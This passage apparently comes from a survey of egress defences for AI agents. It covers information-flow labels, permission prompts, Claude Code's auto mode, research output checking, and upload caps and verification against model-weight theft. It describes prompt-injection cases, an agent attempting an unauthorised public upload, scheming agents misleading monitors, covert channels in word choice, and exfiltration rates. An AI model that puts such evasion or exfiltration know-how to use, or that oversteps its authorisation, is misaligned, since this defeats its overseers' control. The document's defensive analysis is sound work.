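| FlowSeal | Eight kinds of attempt to get private records out of an agent, using three benchmarks | 0–3.3% of private items leaked | 72.4% of harmless tasks |
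| SPA, single requests | AgentDojo, 949 runs under attack | 0% succeeded | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | AgentDojo tasks divided over several requests | 0.2% succeeded | 35.3% |
| APPA | 24 standard agent-security tasks and 20 office scenarios, 1,320 guarded runs | None succeeded | 64.2–91% |

FlowSeal deals with outsiders who simply ask for private information. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that holds a man's psychiatric diagnosis and receives a request from his ex-wife that looks like routine collaboration on a shared document. Prompting the agent to get consent before disclosing anything helps little if the model fails to detect that it is making a disclosure. When requests took this form, one elaborate consent prompt still let 52.2% of the private items leak.

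FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner and intercepts every outgoing message or edit. It releases items to recipients the owner trusts and blocks them for recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation, so the recipient cannot persuade it. FlowSeal reduced leakage in the shared-document attack to 0.5%.

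FlowSeal's results depend heavily on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with automatic refusal, leakage stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With automatic approval, 24.9% of the items leaked. FlowSeal also reduces legitimate sharing. In tests where the owner would have agreed to a disclosure, only 32.7% of the items reached the person who asked, compared with 61–86% under four prompt- or filter-based defenses. This was mainly because the agent asked the owner for consent less often.

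SPA protects agents with memory. In Girrens and Wang's example, on Monday an agent fetches an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA stores the invoice with its labels and shows the planner only a description of it. The planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through every step. The agent then carries out the plan without changes.

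SPA's label checks stopped few additional attacks in these tests and greatly reduced task completion. Without the checks, attacks on single requests succeeded only 0.4% of the time, because the planner never saw the planted text. The checks stopped the remaining four attacks but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On linked requests, they cut attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The 0.2% may be a scoring error, since the benchmark counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plans. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack rarely tests the danger SPA was built to address, a stored value that does harm later.

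AgentDojo has also become an easy test. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the benchmark's planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs, so a defense that did nothing could still record zero successful attacks. They tested APPA on other tasks, using three recent models and two sets of instructions, one of which encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and obey embedded instructions.

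APPA's result of zero successful attacks is more informative because the attacks worked when the guard was off. In the office scenarios, 30–38% of unguarded runs ended in a successful attack. The guard had almost no effect on ordinary work in those scenarios, where agents completed 87–91% of tasks with it and 88–93% without it. It reduced completion more on the standard security tasks, from 83–98% for an unmodified agent to 64–77% under APPA.

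These results call for caution because the team designed the office scenarios to exercise APPA's own features, and the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 tasks. If the runs were independent, seeing no successful attacks would put the true attack success rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, but repeated runs of the same task are weaker evidence. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two versions of FIDES on the office scenarios, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of runs. Those versions lacked rules for some of what the scenarios tested, such as which exact person may receive a file, so the comparison reflects the policies more than FIDES's design.

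### When labels spread too far

Combined labels can only get stricter. An agent that works for long enough will probably read something untrusted and something secret, and from then on the gate blocks much of what it tries to do. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data cannot clear such a block. Microsoft acknowledges that in its framework, one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone explicitly drops it.

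The main objection to information-flow control is that it blocks legitimate work, and the test results support this. The label check stopped about 53% of SPA's runs on single requests, usually because the plan passed information from an untrusted source to an action that required trusted input. Much legitimate work involves doing this. For example, paying an invoice requires using the amount on it, which comes from outside.

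One response is to do the risky reading in an isolated sub-task. APPA can start a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted page. The main agent keeps its old label while the copy reads, and afterwards too if the copy returns nothing. The copy starts with the main agent's label, since otherwise it could be used to strip labels from secrets the agent had already read. However, isolation does not undo actions the copy takes, such as sending an email.

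Another option is to limit the answer to a fixed format. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' examples, the copy reads a public bug report and may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component, and it must choose the last two from fixed lists. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, far too little to hold a planted instruction.

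The answer can still be false. A hostile report could make a critical bug look minor. Fixed formats also protect secrets poorly, because a four-digit PIN fits into a number field and a series of yes-or-no answers can encode almost anything. APPA doesn't treat an answer as trusted or public just because the format is right. Whoever deploys the system has to decide whether to do so.

The third reply is declassification, which means deliberately releasing data that the labels would otherwise block. In APPA, a fixed rule, a person or another model can approve one exact action. The approval does not change the label, so the next action needs a new approval. A trusted program can also make a cleaned copy of the data with a less restrictive label. For example, it might extract only the name of a new employee's mentor from a confidential personnel file.

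With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full APPA system completed 88% of the office tasks, compared with 56.5% without isolated copies and 35% without the list of permitted ways around a block. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. In a separate test of authorized disclosures, APPA withheld all 30 items it should have withheld and delivered 24 of the 30 it should have delivered, while both versions of FIDES withheld all 60.

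Declassification weakens the guarantee. FlowSeal's security proof shows that a protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient only if the separate model wrongly outputs "safe", so the protection depends on that model's accuracy.

### What labels miss

Anything the model writes inherits the labels of what it has read, so paraphrasing does not remove them. Paraphrasing can, however, get past a checker that decides whether to lift a label, and Shim and colleagues name this as the main weakness of FlowSeal's checker. In their test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage from 34.7% to zero. But the test counted only private facts that appeared word for word, so it could not have detected a paraphrased leak.

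An agent's actions can reveal a secret that isn't in its messages. Suppose an agent reads a test result and then books an appointment with a cancer specialist. The booking form may contain only a name and a date, but anyone who sees it can guess the result. One of Shim and colleagues' attacks similarly got the agent to confirm private facts through what it left unchanged in a document.

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies into its output, but not what the agent's choice of actions reveals. SPA covers some of these cases. If a plan contains an instruction such as "if the result is positive, book the specialist", the booking inherits the label of the result. Costa and colleagues judged a guarantee against all such leaks impractical, because it would prevent an agent from taking almost any publicly visible action after reading a secret. The guarantees of FIDES and APPA do not cover covert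 channels such as message timing.

A gate can also work correctly but rely on wrong labels. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, data from an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. Microsoft has asked developers whether this default should be stricter. APPA treats such data as unknown and blocks any action that depends on the missing label until an approved procedure supplies one. This seems the better default, because a forgotten label then causes an interruption that someone will notice.

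Broad labels cause subtler mistakes. GitHub's connector for agents marks everything in a private code repository as trusted. This is reasonable unless an employee pastes in a stranger's bug report, which is then marked as trusted too. Labels can also get lost when data moves between programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes text that is planted in a database and then passed from one agent to another. The second agent's gate can account for the text's origin only if the label is passed with it. Microsoft's prototypes send labels with each tool call and result, but the software at both ends has to support them.

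Finally, labels describe where data came from and who may read it, and content can be harmful even when both are acceptable. Costa and colleagues found attacks that changed the agent's text without leaking anything or altering its actions, and did not count them as successful. For example, a planted email could make a summary come out empty without breaking any rule about secrets. The fake intimate image would also pass, since the owner's request counts as trusted and the image contains no protected record. A photo used to make the image could in principle carry a label that gives the person in it a say over its use, but photos on an ordinary phone have no such label, and the phone's owner could remove one.

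## Release by a person: taps, prompts and trained output checkers

Rules about destinations and labels often leave the final decision to the user. Claude Code's sandbox may prompt the user about an unfamiliar host, and Microsoft's sample policy prompts the user before an agent sends private text to someone new. How useful the user's decision is as a safeguard depends heavily on how the system asks for it. People release output when they tap a suggested reply on a phone, approve an agent's shell command or clear a table of health statistics for publication, but these actions provide very different amounts of protection.

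### A reply that stays hidden until the tap

Android's Private Compute Core, which Google introduced in 2021, is an isolated part of the operating system for AI features that handle very private data, such as the contents of the screen or sound from the microphone. One of these features, Smart Reply, suggests answers to messages. Google's design paper, *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), explains how a suggestion leaves the Core.

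When a friend writes "Dinner at seven?", Android passes the text on the screen to the Core, unless the user or the messaging app has opted out. Smart Reply writes a few suggestions inside the Core. It has no permission to use the internet, and Android lets it communicate only with a fixed list of other programs.

The suggestions still have to appear on the keyboard, which is a separate app and may have internet access, so the Core draws them itself in an area the keyboard can't read. Neither the keyboard nor the messaging app receives a suggested reply until the user taps it, as 9to5Google's *Android's Private Compute Services allow ML features to securely get cloud updates* explains.

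The keyboard can, however, find out how many suggestions are displayed. If the list kept shrinking to match each typed letter, a hostile keyboard could use the count to guess the text. Smart Reply therefore stops filtering after a series of keystrokes.

The tap works well as a gate because the user already has to tap to send the reply. The user reads a few words about a conversation they are already having, and can ignore them without consequence. But a tap shows only that the user wants to send something, and someone who has asked a model for a fake intimate image would tap just as readily.

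Some traffic leaves the Core without a tap, through a separate component called Private Compute Services. This component can download models, and it can look up an item in an online database without revealing which item. It can also help train Google's models. The phone computes a result from its own data, and a cryptographic protocol reveals only the combined results of many phones to the server.

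Google publishes this component's code so that outsiders can check what it sends, but says a few of its dependencies remain closed. The AI features inside the Core can also be closed. Outsiders can therefore verify much of the network path but have to trust Google about some of what happens before data reaches it.

### AICore and the state of the design in 2026

AICore is the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for phones. Zhang and Couque (2024) explain in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that AICore follows the rules of Private Compute Core. It can interact with only a few system packages, and it downloads models through Private Compute Services. According to Google's developer documentation, only a full system update can change the list of packages. AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the input or output.

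With a keyboard that suggests replies, the code that reads the conversation runs in the sandbox and queries Gemini Nano on the keyboard's behalf, so the keyboard never gets the conversation. This tap-to-release design is a feature of Smart Reply that on-device AI in general doesn't have. Many other apps call AICore directly and get the model's answer back once it has passed some safety filters. An app that requests a summary of a recording, for example, receives it without any tap and can send it wherever the app's permissions allow.

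The Core is still in use. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists it among the protections for Magic Cue, which offers useful details during chats and calls. But Magic Cue no longer works only on the phone. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) announced a sealed cloud service that runs larger Gemini models, and promised the same privacy as on-device processing. 9to5Google reported that Magic Cue had begun to use it. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes an added memory that persists across devices. A feature that offers help unprompted can hardly ask permission for each request, so the user's main check is a log of what the phone has already sent.

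Until recently, few people would have found that log. It is off by default, and Google's *Check your Android System Intelligence network data usage* tells users to unlock developer mode by tapping the phone's build number seven to ten times. In *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside*, Siddiqui (2026) found a more accessible version in an August beta of Android 17. It can record some of the outgoing data for up to three days, or all of it for up to 12 hours.

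In October 2026, Google announced a stronger enclosure called AISeal, a protected virtual machine meant to keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the user's data and summarizes their schedule inside this virtual machine, with outbound controls designed to release only the final answer. Running models there through AICore is still only planned.

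### Why approvals lose value with repetition

An agent's permission prompt interrupts a task so that the user can approve or deny a step they may not have thought of. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts in Claude Code. A more recent figure, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. To learn whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

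The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. That doesn't explain why they did worse in longer sessions.

A short calculation shows how little such an approval is worth. If a fraction *p* of commands is dangerous, and users approve a share *a* of the dangerous commands and a share *b* of the safe ones, the chance that an approved command is dangerous is

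*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous. With *a* = 86.4%, as in the experiment, and *b* = 97%, the chance that a command is dangerous falls from 1% before approval to about 0.9% after it, so the user answers a hundred prompts to remove roughly a tenth of the risk.

People gradually stop reading prompts carefully because it takes time and rarely reveals a problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

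Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That preference is sensible for preventing damage to files, but it is a poor guide to egress because read requests can also carry secrets out.

Prompts also tend to omit information that a careful reader would need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

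Permission prompts sometimes appear too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, the program read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading the settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

### Showing the consequence

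*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

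They assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six harmless and six harmful requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
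| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organizing them is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two designs runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The facts in the best prompt came from a monitor that records what the agent does and does not rely on the agent's own description, which a hijacked or scheming agent would have good reason to make misleading.

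Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests in the study were harmful. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so people would probably be less alert. Approval is also slow, since a hundred prompts at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and finds in simulations that a guard that refers more actions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer. But reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another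 group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more. It does suggest that choosing "ask" often postpones a decision that the user will be no better placed to make later.

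### How experienced users supervise

People who use Claude Code a lot tend to stop reviewing individual steps. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, says new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes off track.

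This is a reasonable way to supervise code editing, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It is much weaker as a control on egress, because by the time someone notices a strange upload, the data has left. It also requires a user who can follow what the agent is doing. Anthropic doubts that this will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and run in groups, and it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. For them, it recommends fixed limits set by an administrator.

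### What automated review adds

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which another language model handles most of Claude Code's approvals. Reading files and editing within the project need no review. Riskier actions get a quick check, and those that look suspicious get a slower one with written reasoning. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

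If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do.

Anthropic reports that this system caught roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The test contained only 52 real examples, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

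In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Automated review therefore struggles to judge what has been authorized, a problem that also makes egress rules difficult in general.

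In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. With that rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate, the risk calculated from the earlier formula falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding an inattentive human to the automated reviewer would have helped very little.

Other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In an outside test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attacks on those models succeeded even without safeguards, so auto mode had little to prevent.

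Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic said it would extend this to most Claude apps. The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do absentmindedly than clicking "yes".

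Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This fits its experimental results only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Users seem to engage more with some larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude shows them compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably failed on quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people are reading the plans.

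### Trained checkers in secure research environments

Health and government data services have been paying people to approve or reject outgoing data for much longer. In a trusted research environment, researchers analyze confidential records on the service's computers, and staff check the results before release. OpenSAFELY, a British service for health records, allows only aggregated data out, such as tables and graphs.

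The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes the procedure there. Researchers check their own results, then explain what each file shows and what they have done to protect patients. Two checkers grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and the files leave only when both approve. The checkers have data science experience and must complete formal training and pass an exam.

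Some rules are simple enough to write down. HBS (2026), a health data service in Northern Ireland, forbids table cells with counts below 10, except counts of missing data. If a table shows that one man in a small town has a rare disease, his neighbors may be able to identify him. A zero can be just as revealing, because if none of the patients in a group tested negative, they may all have tested positive. The service therefore permits zeros only where no other value was possible, such as COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018.

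Output checkers have a modest workload compared with people answering an agent's prompts. Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. By late 2022 the service was receiving more than 40 requests a month and had trained over 40 people. With two checkers per request, each person would do about two reviews a month if everyone trained took part. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% of reviews took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than 30.

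Checkers also have time to refuse. OpenSAFELY aims to respond within seven days and did so for 91% of requests, while the Northern Ireland service allows up to 20 working days for final results. Refusing doesn't hold up a checker's own work, as it does for a programmer who has to approve a command to get a task finished. Checkers can also ask for a specific change, which is often more useful than a refusal. Under SATRE, a specification for these environments, there should be a record of what left, when and on whose authority.

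Output checking therefore looks like a much better gate than a permission prompt, though there is less evidence on its accuracy. The Bennett Institute's figures measure volume and speed, not how often checkers miss a revealing result or reject a safe one. Adding a few deliberately unsafe tables to the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would be a good way to test this.

The procedure is also hard to scale. DARE UK, a research data program, says staff must check every output by hand, which is slow for a service with over 800 projects, like the one at the Office for National Statistics. DARE UK is funding work to automate part of the process. Software could reliably find small counts and leave the harder judgments to people. But if checkers only had to confirm the software's result, they too might approve outputs without really checking them.

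### When the reviewer can't see the problem

Trained AI models are hard to check, even for experts with plenty of time. A model can retain information about the records it learned from, and an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was among them, but none of this is visible in the model file. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that most models are too complex to check by hand, and that finding nothing revealing is no reason to conclude that a model is safe.

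The gap has been slow to close. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reports that British environments lacked the tools and knowledge to check models. Researchers could train models there but not take them out, which made their results hard for others to reproduce. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes output checking as established practice for statistics, but with rules that still don't address machine learning models.

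Instead of reading a model, a checker can test it by attacking it. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, software that runs simulated attacks on a trained model and measures how much they reveal. The checker can then judge the results, although interpreting them can take considerable expertise. An average score can also hide a serious risk to one patient, whereas traditional checkers look at every cell in a table. Even a model that passes today's tests may reveal its training data to an attack invented after its release.

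## Limits on how much may leave

A gate can measure the size of outgoing data without understanding the content, even when the traffic is encrypted. A limit on volume is therefore useful against leaks that inspectors may not recognize, such as patient records contained in a trained model, provided that the secret is large.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough. The owner of a paid service has to receive a bill, and the program could hide some of the data in the amount. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program on the same machine could detect. Lampson called this second kind of route a covert channel.

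A chatbot's answers have to leave the device, and each can be worded in many acceptable ways, so the choice of words can encode a hidden message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) cites a 2002 result which implies that inspection can't reliably stop this. If ordinary cryptography works at all, then for every practical test there is a way to hide messages, possibly a slow one, that triggers the test hardly more often than innocent text does.

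Lampson expected that closing every covert channel could take a lot of resources. For customers who could tolerate a small leak, he suggested limiting how much the channels can carry. A volume cap applies this idea to all output leaving a device. The gate only has to count how much leaves, so it can be a very short program or even a slow cable. Such a gate comes much closer than a language model to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to check it completely.

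The count of outgoing bits has to cover every signal the recipient can observe. If a program may send one message a minute and can choose the second when it goes out, the timing carries log₂ 60 extra bits per message, or almost six. A gate can remove this channel by releasing messages on a fixed schedule.

### Few bits, few messages

If a gate lets out exactly *k* bits, the recipient can receive at most 2ᵏ different messages. One bit allows two messages, and ten bits allow 1,024.

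Suppose the secret consists of *n* random bits, the recipient knows nothing about it, and the cap allows *k* bits to leave. There are then at most 2ᵏ possible messages, and each can lead the recipient to only one guess, so at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible secrets can be guessed correctly. The chance of recovering the whole secret is therefore at most 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ, however clever the sender is. Someone who receives 246 bits about a 256-bit key has at best a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it on the first try. If they can test guesses, they can try all 1,024 candidates, so a cap protects a secret well only if it is far below the secret's size.

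Some proposals for containing a powerful AI rely on the same limit. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke describe a "low-bandwidth Oracle", an AI that can only answer questions and has very few possible answers. An AI that writes freely might persuade its readers to release it. If the AI can only choose one of eight fixed answers, it sends three bits, and its operators can decide in advance how they would act on each answer and whether any answer would be dangerous.

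As with APPA's fixed-format answers, the choice can still be wrong, and the total amount of information that leaves grows with every question. If engineers ask which of two valves to open, a wrong one-bit answer is enough to cause an accident.

### How long stolen weights would take to leak

Model weights are well suited to a cap because they are so large. Suppose an attacker controls the servers that run a model and sends the weights out disguised as answers to customers. The time this takes is

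*T* = *W* / (*f* × *C*),

where *W* is the size of the weights, *C* is the daily cap and *f* is the share of the cap that the attacker can use.

If a company sends its customers 1 terabyte (TB) of text a day, it can't set the daily cap below 1 TB without leaving some customers without answers. An attacker who used the whole cap could send out a model with 1 TB of weights in one day. The time needed depends on the ratio of weights to daily traffic, so it stays the same if both grow tenfold. The attacker can also compress the weights, which shortens the time by some constant factor.

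The cap has to apply to the whole site. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which could be over before anyone reacted. They note that a security team can step in if the leak lasts days or weeks, and that the model may no longer be worth stealing if it takes many months or years. A defender therefore wants to make a leak that would take one day last much longer.

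Ryan Greenblatt proposed a more ambitious cap in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If everything a data center sends out during a model's life is smaller than the weights, an attacker can't get the weights out over the network. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. (A token is the small piece of text a language model produces at each step.) If the company could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up only 10 TB.

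Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would at least be a useful line of defense. He is not a security expert and described the analysis as rough. He also acknowledged that an attacker who controls the servers could secretly run the model there without moving the weights. A cap does little to prevent this, although the attacker would lose access once the company regained control.

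Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and if unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic hopes to lower it until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's network would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. The controls also made engineers find out what data was leaving and why, which was an immediate benefit.

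In its full report, Anthropic calls this control more experimental than most of the hundred or so others it introduced, many of which are standard practice elsewhere. The company says it may eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection, and it sees the cap as preparation for that. The security level it was implementing did not cover attacks by nation-states, which are among the more likely to steal a leading model.

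### Making legitimate traffic smaller

A company can lower its cap without cutting off customers if it compresses the answers it sends them. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner data center, and an outer data center serves customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the company could accept losing.

The inner center uses arithmetic coding to encode each answer, based on the weaker model's predictions. A token that the weaker model assigns probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A token with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. The outer center runs the same weaker model to recover the exact text.

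Some data never has to leave the inner center. Customers already have their own prompts, and rejected drafts and most of the model's reasoning can stay inside. The company's researchers, who may use the model heavily, could work at a guarded site next door.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far compression can go. The last column applies their ratios to the one-day example:

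| What leaves the data center | Tested on | Size compared with the original | Time to leak 1 TB at full use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Uncompressed text | – | 1 | 1 day |
| Text compressed with gzip, a standard tool | Chatbot conversations | 0.77 | 1.3 days |
| Text compressed with a general language model | Chatbot conversations | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Text compressed with a model adapted to the topic | Chatbot conversations | 0.09 | 11 days |
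| The most compressible of ten short rewrites | Competition mathematics | 0.034 | 29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and code | 0.0006–0.0037 | 270–1,700 days |

The rewriting result looks better partly because the mathematics answers were easier to compress. Compression alone shrank them to between 0.063 and 0.073 of their original size, so asking for a concise version roughly halved the traffic. Rewriting also changes the wording the customer receives, and a terse answer may be less useful to someone trying to learn.

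Exact compression can also fail in practice, because both data centers must calculate identical probabilities and small rounding differences between machines can garble the rest of a message.

The best exact method uses roughly 1.4 bits per token, far more than the 0.1 bits Greenblatt hoped for. Even at 1 bit per token, the books in his example would take up as much space as the weights. Current compression can give defenders extra days or weeks, but it doesn't bring a model's lifetime output below the size of its weights at the traffic levels in either example.

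The arithmetic also depends on the company sending mostly text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, studied caps on traffic between groups of chips, which are meant to show outsiders whether a company is training models or only running them. At one request every two seconds, text stayed well below their limit of 1 MB per second, while image generation peaked at about 0.7 MB per second. Loading a model exceeded the limit. A company that makes images would need a looser egress cap, and one that moves weights between sites would need an exception that an attacker might try to use.

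### Ten answers from a stronger model

The method in the last row of the table uses the low-bandwidth oracle as a form of compression. A small model attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a certain step is correct. A larger model answers them, and the small model revises its work. The larger model can run its own copy of the small one to generate the questions, so only the ten answers have to leave. They take ten bits, while a full answer to a competition mathematics problem averaged about 18,000.

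Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Opus 4.5 as the large one. On problems that only the larger models had solved, Haiku used the ten answers to correct 23–72% of its failures in five easier problem sets and 7–38% in three harder ones.

Haiku made most of that improvement without Opus's help. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions, and on six of the eight sets it scored within five percentage points of its score with Opus's help. On two of those six, it did better alone. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems, of which Haiku corrected 67% by itself. Opus could also see the correct solutions, which it would not have in real use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten improved the results only a little more.

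Weak questions seem to be the bottleneck. Haiku sometimes checked every step of an approach that was wrong from the start. On coding problems, it asked about details such as error handling and missed the bug. When Opus wrote the questions, Haiku's success on coding problems rose from 38% to 52%. Better questioners might make the method useful, but for now a company couldn't set its cap on the assumption that ten bits are enough for every customer.

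Rinberg and colleagues suggest a layered system in which the most capable model sends only such answers to a weaker model, which writes the reply to the user. This would also restrict a model working against its overseers. With only ten bits, it could hardly dictate a hidden flaw in a program, although it could still confirm that a flawed step was correct.

### Checking answers against recomputed ones

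A cap limits how much output leaves the device, but an attacker can still choose what to send. A company can limit that choice by running the same prompts again on a trusted computer and comparing the answers.

Language models normally pick each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the choice is almost fixed. In the 2025 experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding differences left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions. If the verifier would accept *m* tokens at some position, an attacker can hide at most log₂ *m* bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding up these limits across all positions gives an upper limit on the undetected leak, however the attacker encodes the data.

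In the paper's test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of the information the channel could otherwise carry. The theft in the one-day example would then take more than 200 days, because a thief avoiding detection could get out at most about 5 GB a day. The paper gives the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, and the difference would matter a great deal at a terabyte a day.

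The check takes fairly little compute. The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it token by token, and it only needs to check a random sample of the traffic. But the guarantee depends on an honest verifier, reliable logs, a sample that the attacker can't predict, and the absence of other channels such as timing.

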